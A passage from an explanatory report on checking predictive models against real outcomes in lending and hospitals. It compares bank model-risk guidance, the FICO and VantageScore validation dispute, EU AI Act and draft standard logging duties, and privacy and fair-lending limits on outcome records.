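| Outcomes analysis of vendor models | Banks should do it "using the bank's own outcomes" | It is sound practice, with no mention of whose outcomes |
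| Monitoring by the vendor | Banks should expect it, and expect to see the results | No stated expectation |
| Results consistently outside the bank's limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Overrides | Banks should evaluate the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |

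The first row matters most to a deployer. A bank could now argue, as it could not under the 2011 text, that a vendor's analysis of loans from many lenders is enough, even if those borrowers differ from its own. The words "fit for purpose" suggest that it isn't, because a model's fitness depends on who uses it and for what.

The new guidance also has a narrower reach. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Smaller banks are probably more dependent on vendors, so the change removes pressure from the banks where independent checks may be rarest. The guidance does not cover credit unions, which have a different regulator.

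Unlike the EU's duties for credit scoring, SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies state that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers a machine-learning model that predicts default, but not a language model that drafts a credit report for a loan officer. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

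Bankers welcomed the revised guidance. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, who said the old guidance predated generative AI and had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty". Nichols expected the revision to help community banks in particular.

An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old rules suited language models poorly but objects to the agencies removing them without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test such systems. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr argued more broadly in June that bank supervision had weakened, partly through less emphasis on risk management, according to Orrick (2026).

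Both sides have a point about language models, which often have no single outcome to back-test. Credit scores do have one, so the methods in the 2011 text still work for them, and a bank loses nothing by continuing to use those methods.

### Testing the claims of FICO and VantageScore

The American mortgage market is an unusually open example of checking a vendor's claims against loan outcomes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them, so they lose money when borrowers default. For decades they required a credit score called Classic FICO. In 2022, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T.

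The two companies then published historical scores alongside the repayment records of tens of millions of loans. They released the VantageScore 4.0 data in July 2024 and the FICO 10T data in July 2026 (FHFA, *Credit Scores*, 2026). All approved lenders have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 since September 2026. FHFA aims for a full rollout of FICO 10T by September 2028 (Once, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, 2026).

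VantageScore (2025), a company owned by the three national credit bureaus, used the data to compare VantageScore 4.0 with Classic FICO. It reported that its score captured 11.2% more defaults among the highest-risk borrowers and was 3.5% better overall at predicting which borrowers would fall 90 days behind within two years. For loans made in 2019, just before the pandemic, it claimed an advantage of 48.5%.

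The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, rechecked VantageScore's analysis and found two flaws, according to National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* (2025). A borrower has a score from each of the three credit bureaus. VantageScore averaged these scores for its own model but used the mortgage companies' older method, usually the middle score, for Classic FICO. It also limited the 2019 comparison to loans with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. After correcting both flaws, AEI found a 4.1% advantage for Classic FICO.

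An invented example shows why the limit of 720 matters. Two scores, A and B, each divide 400 borrowers into low and high.

| | Low on B | High on B |
|---|---|---|
| Low on A | 16 of 100 default | 8 of 100 default |
| High on A | 8 of 100 default | 4 of 100 default |

Scores A and B are equally good, because borrowers who are low on either one default at 12% and those who are high default at 6%. Among only the borrowers who are low on A, score A can no longer separate anyone, while B still separates a group that defaults at 16% from one that defaults at 8%. Choosing loans by their Classic FICO score puts Classic FICO at the same disadvantage as A.

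VantageScore (2025) repeated the 2019 comparison using the middle score for both models and the same limit of 720, and still found an advantage of 40.8%. The averaging therefore seems to have mattered much less than the choice of loans. Selecting the loans by one of the two scores makes the comparison unfair, although VantageScore defends the choice as a stress test of the borrowers most likely to default, who are a reasonable group to study.

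The full data have a milder version of the same problem. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac typically avoid loans with Classic FICO scores under 620, and FICO argues in National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back* that this makes its older score look weaker than it is. VantageScore (2025) agrees that the data include only loans that Classic FICO allowed through, but maintains that this favors Classic FICO. FICO has the better argument about how well each score ranks borrowers, for the reason given in the example. VantageScore also claims that its score would identify millions of creditworthy people whom Classic FICO excludes. No one can test that claim with these data, because people without loans have no repayment record.

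Outside estimates of VantageScore 4.0's advantage over Classic FICO are mostly small. AEI found that the riskiest tenth of loans by VantageScore 4.0 contained 32.9% of defaults, compared with 32.0% by Classic FICO. That is a relative difference of about 3%, or about one more default found for a lender with 100 defaults. JPMorgan analysts, whom VantageScore cites as support, found that it captured 2% to 4% more delinquent loans. The Urban Institute put the advantage at 3.4% on similar measures. VantageScore points out that 3% of the defaults in a portfolio worth trillions of dollars is a lot of money.

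*Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026) reports a different result for FICO's newer score, FICO 10T, which did better than VantageScore 4.0 on all three measures and for every year of loans. The study examined 46 million mortgages from 2013 to 2025 for the actuarial firm Milliman. FICO commissioned the work and described the results in *The GSE Data Is Public*. FICO 10T's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, one of the three measures, was more than 6% higher. This statistic is the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below any given point.

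Percentages like these can make an improvement seem larger than it is. The Gini coefficient, another of the three measures, equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so a 5% gain in Gini from 0.40 to 0.42 corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 0.70 to only 0.71.

Each company has also promoted research that favors its own product and questioned the independence of research that doesn't.

| Who ran the analysis | Funding or other ties | Main result |
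|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | Its own analysis | VantageScore 4.0 beats Classic FICO |
| AEI | FICO had sponsored AEI events, according to VantageScore | Little difference between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO |
| Urban Institute | A forum with FICO among its paying members, according to VantageScore | VantageScore 4.0 slightly ahead of Classic FICO |
| Milliman | FICO commissioned it | FICO 10T beats VantageScore 4.0 |
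| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Their own assessment | Recommended FICO 10T and not VantageScore 4.0, according to FICO |

VantageScore made the allegation about the Urban Institute in *Missing the Mark* (2024). Even if FICO's money influenced the institute's study, the result slightly favored VantageScore. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's assessment deserves particular weight because they bear the losses, though FHFA reports that both new scores passed the required tests.

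The results are more compatible than the arguments suggest. VantageScore 4.0 seems to be about as good as Classic FICO or slightly better, and FICO 10T seems to be better than VantageScore 4.0. AEI could find the flaws in VantageScore's analysis only because the data was public and it could analyze the same loans.

The dispute also shows why a lender's own ledger should record the system version and every score the lender obtained, including those it did not use. FICO argues that VantageScore removed medical debts from its score after the official tests, so the tested version may not be the one in the published data. Lenders can also choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, and a lender that always submits the higher score will make its borrowers look safer than they are.

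A single lender would probably have too few defaults to tell which of two similar scores is better. FICO offers lenders free FICO 10T scores to test beside Classic FICO on their own loans. But if two scores disagree about one defaulter in ten, detecting a difference as small as AEI's would take roughly 10,000 defaults. Pooled data are therefore better for choosing between similar scores, though a lender's own data are better for checking whether its borrowers default at the rates expected for their scores. Some investors are also waiting for more evidence. In *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data*, Nunes (2026) reports that Fitch Ratings will rate mortgage pools if alternative scores account for 10% or less.

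### What hospitals can adopt

Much of this routine would work in a hospital. A hospital can record the event rate it expects at each score, group patients by month and system version, and decide in advance what gap requires action. It can run a rival sepsis model silently alongside the current one and compare both models' predictions with what happened. It can also calculate a PSI from its patients' scores, which might reveal a broken laboratory feed within days, though a stable PSI would not prove that the alerts still work. Effective challenge also applies, because an analyst who finds a problem needs someone with the authority to change the threshold or turn the model off.

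Hospitals have two advantages over lenders. They usually learn the outcome within days or weeks, so they can back-test a model before the vendor replaces it. They can also find out what happened to patients with low scores, whereas a lender does not learn whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

The main obstacle is defining the outcome. A lender's payment system automatically records the date of a missed payment, and two auditors would nearly always agree that a borrower is 90 days late. Default is sometimes ambiguous. For example, many borrowers had permission to pause their mortgage payments during the pandemic, so some of the recorded delinquencies on 2019 loans may not be what a lender would normally call a default. But sepsis is much harder to define, and the AUROC at Mass General Brigham depended on which definition the researchers used.

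Recalibration is also riskier in a hospital. If a lender expects 12% of the borrowers in a score band to default and only 6% do, it can reasonably lower the expected rate. A hospital that finds half as many sepsis cases as it expected should estimate how many cases treatment prevented before it lowers its expected rate.

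## What laws and technical standards require to be logged

SR 26-2 recommends that American banks compare a model's forecasts with outcomes, but this guidance is not binding. The European Union's AI Act will require many vendors and deployers to keep event logs, which show what their AI systems did. An organization that also wants to know what happened to the patient or borrower would have to track that on its own initiative.

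### The EU AI Act

The Act, which calls the vendor the "provider", requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Credit scoring is high-risk because it appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including many medical devices. A sepsis model sold in Europe would usually count as a medical device.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, the logs should help people detect emerging risks or significant changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

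The Act lists specific fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a suspect's face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The list does not include whether the match was correct. Providers of credit and medical systems must work out for themselves which events to log for the three purposes.

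Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act cover log storage. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the amended text. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose of the high-risk AI system", and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same period for deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a lender uses a credit model that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold all the logs. Regulators can request access to them, but neither article gives the lender a right to a copy.

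Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The provider writes those instructions. If they require a hospital to check that laboratory results reach the model and alerts reach the wards, the hospital could probably comply without counting its sepsis cases. It would need something close to an outcome ledger if it had to compare alerts with diagnoses every quarter.

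Deployers must report some outcomes. If they identify a serious incident, such as a death to which the system contributed, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. But a hospital's reports of two deaths would not be enough to calculate a sepsis model's sensitivity.

Article 26 may even discourage some deployers from checking their results. A deployer that has reason to believe that normal use may create an unacceptable risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. A hospital might have to do this if it analyzed its results and found that the model misses most sepsis cases among dialysis patients. It would have less reason to suspect a problem if it never checked, so a cautious manager could see the duty, though sensible, as a reason not to keep a ledger.

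The EU AI Act treats a financial institution's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the institution complies with EU financial-services law on internal governance. The institution keeps its AI logs with the other documentation that financial law requires, possibly for much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to record outcomes. It obliges them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its life. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If that purpose is to predict default, a provider can hardly assess performance without knowing who defaulted.

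The provider depends on its customers for this information, which weakens the requirement. Under Article 72, data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". No article clearly requires a lender to match its model's advice with repayments, or a hospital to match alerts with diagnoses. A provider that asks for outcomes and receives none could argue that it did what it could.

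The Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation. It must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The Commission could use the template to ask providers which outcomes they collect, from how many deployers and for which groups of people.

Before a lender first uses a high-risk credit-scoring system, the Act requires it to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and name the groups likely to be affected. The lender must update the assessment if those details change, but the Act does not require it to compare results between the groups afterwards. The July 2026 amendment extends the permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, but does not itself require this use.

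### When the duties begin

The duties for credit scoring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them shortly before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and other Annex III uses, and August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products.

Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. A credit model that is on the EU market before December 2, 2027 must comply only if it undergoes a substantial modification after that date. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Routine updates might not qualify, so a lender could use a model from 2026 for years without any logging duty under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August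 2, 2030 at the latest.

The rules for medical devices could also become narrower. Under the amended text, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where existing product law offers equal or better protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to monitor the device and keep any logs it controls.

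### What six months of events leaves out

In the earlier example of a loan officer who overrode a credit model, a log that meets the Act's requirements could show the model's advice and perhaps the override. It would not show that the borrower kept up with the payments, which makes the override look right.

Deleting logs early makes it harder to add the outcome later. In the invented cohort of 2,000 loans from January 2024, 16 borrowers had defaulted after six months and 121 after 24 months. A lender that deleted every log at six months would have no log for the other 105 when they defaulted. Its payment system would still show the defaults, but the lender might not know which model version had scored those borrowers or what information the model had used.

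Six months is the minimum. A regulator could reasonably argue that the "appropriate" period for a credit model lasts until the lender knows whether the loan was repaid, but the Act does not specify this. Deployers can keep logs longer if privacy law allows it, and a lender that wants to evaluate its model will need to do so.

A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, so six months is long enough to match each alert with a diagnosis. Six months is too short for some later analyses, though. A ward with 10 alerts a month would have about 60 on file at any time, roughly a third of the number it needed in the earlier example to detect a fall in PPV. If the vendor released a new version in September, the hospital would also have no inputs from the previous winter to test it on.

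### The international logging standard

The Act describes logging in general terms, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers therefore have a strong reason to log what the standard lists, and perhaps little more.

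ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). It applies to AI systems generally and works alongside an organization's risk management. The table applies the draft's description of a log entry to the earlier sepsis example.

| Part of a log entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | March 4, 2026, 2:15 a.m. |
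| Source | Sepsis model 2 |
| Type of event | Prediction |
| Content | Temperature, heart rate and other inputs; score of 14 |
| Priority | High |

A doctor's override would be a separate entry. The draft requires software to link related entries where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. People can add notes by hand, and other computer systems can add entries. A hospital could therefore record outcomes in the same format by adding an entry when the patient meets the definition of sepsis and linking it to the alert.

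The draft allows this but does not appear to be written with it in mind. The organization chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify its choice in the technical documentation. VDE's summary of the information to log concentrates on software faults. It lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. A sepsis model can give a low score to a patient who becomes dangerously ill that night without any software fault to log.

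The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or correct one, so a wrong prediction would technically also be an error. But software can log such an error only after someone has supplied the true value. The draft also lists a "user request outcome" among the events that can trigger logging. The name suggests the result of a request to the software, such as a completed calculation, rather than what later happens to a patient.

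The draft includes an information model, which is a sample structure for storing log data. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the contents list of the German edition, labels the model informative, so organizations can use it as an example but do not have to adopt it. Two vendors could therefore both follow the standard and still produce logs that a hospital cannot easily combine.

### The European draft

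A second standard, prEN 18229-1, connects this general method to the AI Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European one builds on it and shows how its requirements correspond to the Act. This division follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies to avoid duplicating work.

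CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is mainly for organizations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. It aims for traceability, which for Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or provider should be able to use that account to check that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A credit model could pass this check and still badly underestimate seasonal workers' risk of default.

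The draft's definition of an event would still cover outcomes. It includes almost any change, as well as expected changes that fail to occur, so a missed loan payment could qualify. One of the draft's examples is a change in the accuracy of predictions, which nobody can measure directly without outcomes. To log such changes, a provider would need repayment or diagnosis data from its customers.

The draft's approach to storage is more useful to deployers than a fixed six-month period. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That might take weeks for a death after a missed sepsis case, or years for a family that lost its home after a wrongly declined loan. The rule would cover the loan case only if the provider had classed that harm as irreversible.

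Neither standard was complete by the summer of 2026. Smith reported on June 5 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, uses the title ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international text is finished or nearly so, but it still shows the European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on May 30, 2027, about six months before the credit-scoring duties begin.

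Comments on the draft standard prEN 18229-1 may have little effect on its first edition. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on some drafts after a successful enquiry and address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, a hospital that asked for an outcome field would have to wait for the second edition.

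### Gaps reported to NIST

Missing standards are a problem in the United States too. For a NIST report that imposes no duties, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts, plus staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI after launch. Some did not know what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. One said that metrics were calculated differently for each use of AI, so the organization could not build shared monitoring tools.

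Rao and colleagues also found that vendors and deployers share too little information. A vendor may not know how customers use its model unless those customers monitor their use and report it. Deployers often cannot see what data a model uses or how outside applications handle their own data. Even organizations willing to share information face legal obstacles, because activity logs may contain personal data that they cannot share without consent, and a vendor may have promised business customers confidentiality. Monitoring under Article 72 will depend on the same exchange of information.

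Incident reports are also hard to combine because each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria. The workshops and papers show which problems experts raise but don't measure how common those problems are among hospitals and lenders. The report is most relevant to generative AI.

### American rules on health records and hiring

The main federal rule on AI in health records, HTI-1, requires disclosure rather than logging. The health department's technology office published it in January 2024, and it applies to vendors of certified health-record software. Since January 2025, these vendors have had to give hospitals facts about each predictive model they supply, such as its purpose, training data, accuracy and fairness tests, and update schedule. They must also provide the model's accuracy on local data and any studies of its effect on patients, or state that this information is unavailable.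 The rule does not require vendors or hospitals to follow patients and record their outcomes.

In December 2025, the same office proposed a package of changes called HTI-5, which would remove these disclosure requirements. Hospitals should check whether the change has taken effect before relying on the rule. Without the requirements, hospitals could still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but there would no longer be a common minimum for disclosure.

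Since October 1, 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The rule covers data that the system used or produced, which can include the hiring decision. An employer that ranks applicants with AI would therefore need to keep their scores and a record of whom it hired.

That is enough to compare hiring rates between groups, but not to test whether the scores predicted good work. The regulations do not require the employer to add later performance reviews, and the employer will never have reviews for the applicants it rejected. Four years does give an employer time to add reviews of the people it hired.

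The table summarizes the rules and draft standards.

| Instrument | Who must log | What | For how long | Outcomes included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Vendor, by building logging into the system | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | The system must be able to log throughout its life | No |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Vendor, for logs it controls | Automatic event logs | At least six months | No |
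| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer, for logs it controls | Automatic event logs | At least six months; banks follow financial law | Only in reports of serious incidents |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Vendor | Data on performance, possibly from deployers | The system's lifetime | Not named, but often needed to assess performance |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Organizations that adopt it | Events selected by risk | Depends on the law and the organization's policy | Possible, but not a stated aim |
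| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Mainly vendors that adopt it | Events that serve Article 12's purposes | If harm is irreversible, until someone can identify and attribute it | Possible, but not a stated aim |
| HTI-1 (proposed for cuts) | Nobody; vendors of certified health-record software disclose facts | Facts about each predictive model | No logging period | Only existing studies, if the vendor has any |
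| California employment rules | Employer | Data the system used or produced | At least four years | Hiring decisions, but not later job performance |

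## Privacy law and the limits on detailed records

Logging rules set a minimum for what an organization keeps, while privacy law limits how much it may keep and for how long. An outcome ledger soon reaches those limits. To find out whether a sepsis model misses more cases in one ethnic group, for example, a hospital has to link each patient's ethnicity, alerts and later diagnosis. If the group is small, it needs several years of these records. Privacy law puts pressure on the hospital to keep fewer sensitive details, delete them sooner and link them less.

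Detailed outcome records and privacy limits both protect patients. Auditors may find from the records that the model fails one group of patients, but if the records leaked, an employer could learn that a named patient had sepsis after chemotherapy.

### The GDPR's principles

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Its principle of purpose limitation requires an organization to state why it collects data, and bars later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. A hospital records a diagnosis to treat the patient, and a lender records payments to manage the loan. Testing the AI that advised on the same treatment or loan is close to those purposes, so the deployer has a good argument that this use is compatible. Giving the records to a vendor to develop an unrelated product would be much harder to defend.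 The deployer can list testing as a purpose in the dated document that fixes the outcome label, and in the privacy notice given to patients or borrowers.

Data minimization requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. Adequacy is a reason to record ethnicity in the ledger, because ethnic groups can't be compared without it. But every field needs a justification. In the earlier loan example, an age range of 30–39 is enough without a date of birth. The reason for the override could read "temporary fall in income" without mentioning parental leave. Free-text advice is harder to trim, because the prompt may contain much of a patient's chart. A hospital could keep the full text only for the random sample of drafts that reviewers grade.

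Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. A lender that measures outcomes at 24 months can justify keeping entries for that long, and probably for another year or so to run them through a new version of the model. After that, it could delete the individual entries and keep the totals. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous totals, so the lender can keep them indefinitely.

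People can also ask an organization to erase their data in some circumstances, which conflicts with an append-only ledger. One solution is to keep the personal details in a separate table and store in the ledger only a code calculated from those details and a random secret. If the organization deletes the details and the secret, the code reveals nothing useful about the person, and an auditor can still check that nobody has altered the other entries.

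The GDPR is stricter about "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnicity and religion but not age or sex. An organization may use them only under a listed exception. Hospitals can usually rely on the exception for providing care and managing health services, subject to national law. A lender has no comparable exception for ethnicity and could ask for explicit consent, but the borrowers who agree may differ from those who refuse.

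### The AI Act's new rule on sensitive data

Until July 2026, the AI Act allowed only vendors of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect bias, so it was unclear whether a lender could legally use such data to test a purchased credit model on its own customers. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, points out that a credit model can show no bias in development and still discriminate among a particular lender's customers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reflects this reasoning in a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

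Deployers may use the data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. CMS describes this harm test as applying only to systems that are not high-risk, but in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, it also applies to deployers of high-risk systems. The difference matters little for a sepsis or credit model, because any bias worth investigating would probably meet the test.

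Article 4a also sets six conditions.

| Condition | Likely effect on a ledger |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, cannot do the job | The deployer has to consider less sensitive data first |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonyms | Ethnicity stays out of marketing files and other uses |
| Access only for authorized people, with documentation | The deployer records who views the data |
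| No transfer to other parties or access by them | The vendor can see totals but not individual entries |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Ethnicity may have to go before the other fields |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The deployer explains why other data were not enough |

The deletion rule fits continuous monitoring poorly. If a hospital finds that its model misses more sepsis cases in one ethnic group, lowers the threshold in March and deletes the ethnicity data, it can't check in September whether the gap has returned. The hospital could argue that the bias isn't corrected until several months of results confirm the change, but Article 4a doesn't address this. It also doesn't specify whether a contractor working on the deployer's instructions counts as another party, which matters to a small lender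 without its own analyst.

There is also some doubt about whether Article 4a satisfies the GDPR. According to CMS, two EU data-protection bodies warned in January 2026 that the article's permissive word "may" could leave its status as a legal basis uncertain. The regulation's introductory text supports deployers because it calls bias detection a substantial public interest and links Article 4a to the relevant GDPR exception, but a court would make the final decision.

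Article 4a does not require anyone to test for bias. A lender that has never recorded ethnicity still has to ask for it or estimate it to run such a test. The restrictions also apply to estimates, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special-category rules also protect data that indirectly reveal such facts.

### Quality review and research in American hospitals

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is more favorable to hospital ledgers. It lets a hospital use patient records without each patient's permission for "health care operations", which include assessing quality and evaluating outcomes. Matching sepsis alerts with diagnoses to choose an alert threshold is one such use. The hospital must still limit the data to the minimum necessary. It can share records with a vendor that helps with the review,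 under a contract that restricts what the vendor does with them.

The work becomes research if the hospital designs it to produce generalizable knowledge, meaning conclusions that apply beyond the hospital. HIPAA then requires the patients' written permission or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. A board can grant a waiver if the privacy risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver, as is often true of a study of thousands of old records. Separate federal rules on human research, which cover federally funded studies and some others, may also require ethics review.

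Whether a project is quality review or research depends on its purpose. A monthly PPV report for each ward is quality review, even if the hospital later publishes what it learned. A study of whether the model works in hospitals generally is research. Randomly withholding alerts from 500 patients could be either, but it may put patients at risk, so the hospital should consult its ethics board before it starts.

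HIPAA does not cover data once identifiers are removed, but removing them can also remove useful detail. The standard method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including every part of a date except the year. A hospital could then no longer tell whether an alert came before the sepsis, unless it first replaced the dates with intervals such as "diagnosis 5.3 hours after alert". It can instead keep the dates in a "limited data set", which omits names and other direct identifiers, and share it for research or quality review under a written agreement.

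### Race in American lending

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, lists the exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. The main one is for home loans, where lenders generally have to request ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor lending. The ban does not cover age, so the invented loan entry could include an age range but not the borrower's sex.

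Another exception covers some small-business loans. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* reports that a 2026 rule narrowed this data collection to lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year. Those lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply, according to the CFPB.

A lender may also ask about race for a "self-test" of its compliance with ECOA. It must tell applicants that answering is optional, that it is checking its own compliance, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on the answer or a refusal to answer. The self-test must produce information the lender could not get from its existing loan files, so a routine analysis of the ledger doesn't qualify.

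In 2026, the CFPB kept the ban on asking applicants about race but removed a major reason for measuring racial gaps. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21. Under the rule, ECOA no longer covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a group without intent to discriminate. Lenders still may not deliberately use neutral criteria as stand-ins for race.

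The CFPB reasoned that ECOA, unlike other civil-rights laws, does not mention effects, and that liability for effects could push lenders to consider race to avoid gaps. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. Some critics argued that disparate impact is especially important for AI because it is hard to prove intent behind an automated model. They have a point about purchased models, since a lender that buys a model without a race input may have no discriminatory intent to uncover, so only comparing outcomes can reveal a gap.

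Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating race to check their compliance. The agency declined, explaining that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws. The rule doesn't forbid such analysis, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) advises that it may continue.

Lenders still have legal reasons to check for disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, includes disparate impact. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that New Jersey's regulations expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and that officials in Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois may continue to pursue such cases. The federal position could change. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity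 Act Protections* describes a lawsuit, pending in August 2026, that asks a court to cancel the CFPB's rule.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders that can't ask about race often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, taken from census data, and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

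P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

For example, suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White. The applicant's neighborhood has 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 White Americans. The weights are 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.9, or 63%.

Mistakes in these estimates can make a racial gap look either smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender declines 30% of its 1,000 Black applicants and 20% of its 4,000 White applicants. The method labels 900 applicants as Black, but 200 of those are White, and it misses 300 Black applicants. The table shows two possible patterns of decisions. In one, race affects decisions equally in every neighborhood. In the other, decisions depend only on the neighborhood, and the labels follow neighborhood exactly.

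| | Applicants | Declined if race matters everywhere | Declined if only neighborhood matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labeled Black | 700 | 210 | 242 |
| Black, labeled White | 300 | 90 | 58 |
| White, labeled Black | 200 | 40 | 69 |
| White, labeled White | 3,800 | 760 | 731 |
| True gap | | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gap using labels | | 7 points | 15 points |
| Gap using probabilities | | 5 points | 10 points |

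If race affects decisions in every neighborhood, wrong labels mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap. If only neighborhood affects decisions, the applicants labeled Black are those from the neighborhoods with the most declined applications. This leaves out Black applicants who live elsewhere and fare better, so the measured gap is too large.

A lender can also use the probabilities directly, counting each applicant labeled Black as 78% Black (700 of 900) and every other applicant as 7% (300 of 4,100). This measures the gap correctly if outcomes depend only on neighborhood, but shows about half the real gap if race affects outcomes within every neighborhood. The lender can't tell from the estimates alone which is the case. If it also makes home loans, it can test the method on those applicants, because many of them will have reported their race. The errors may differ for car loans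 or credit cards.

### What each safeguard costs

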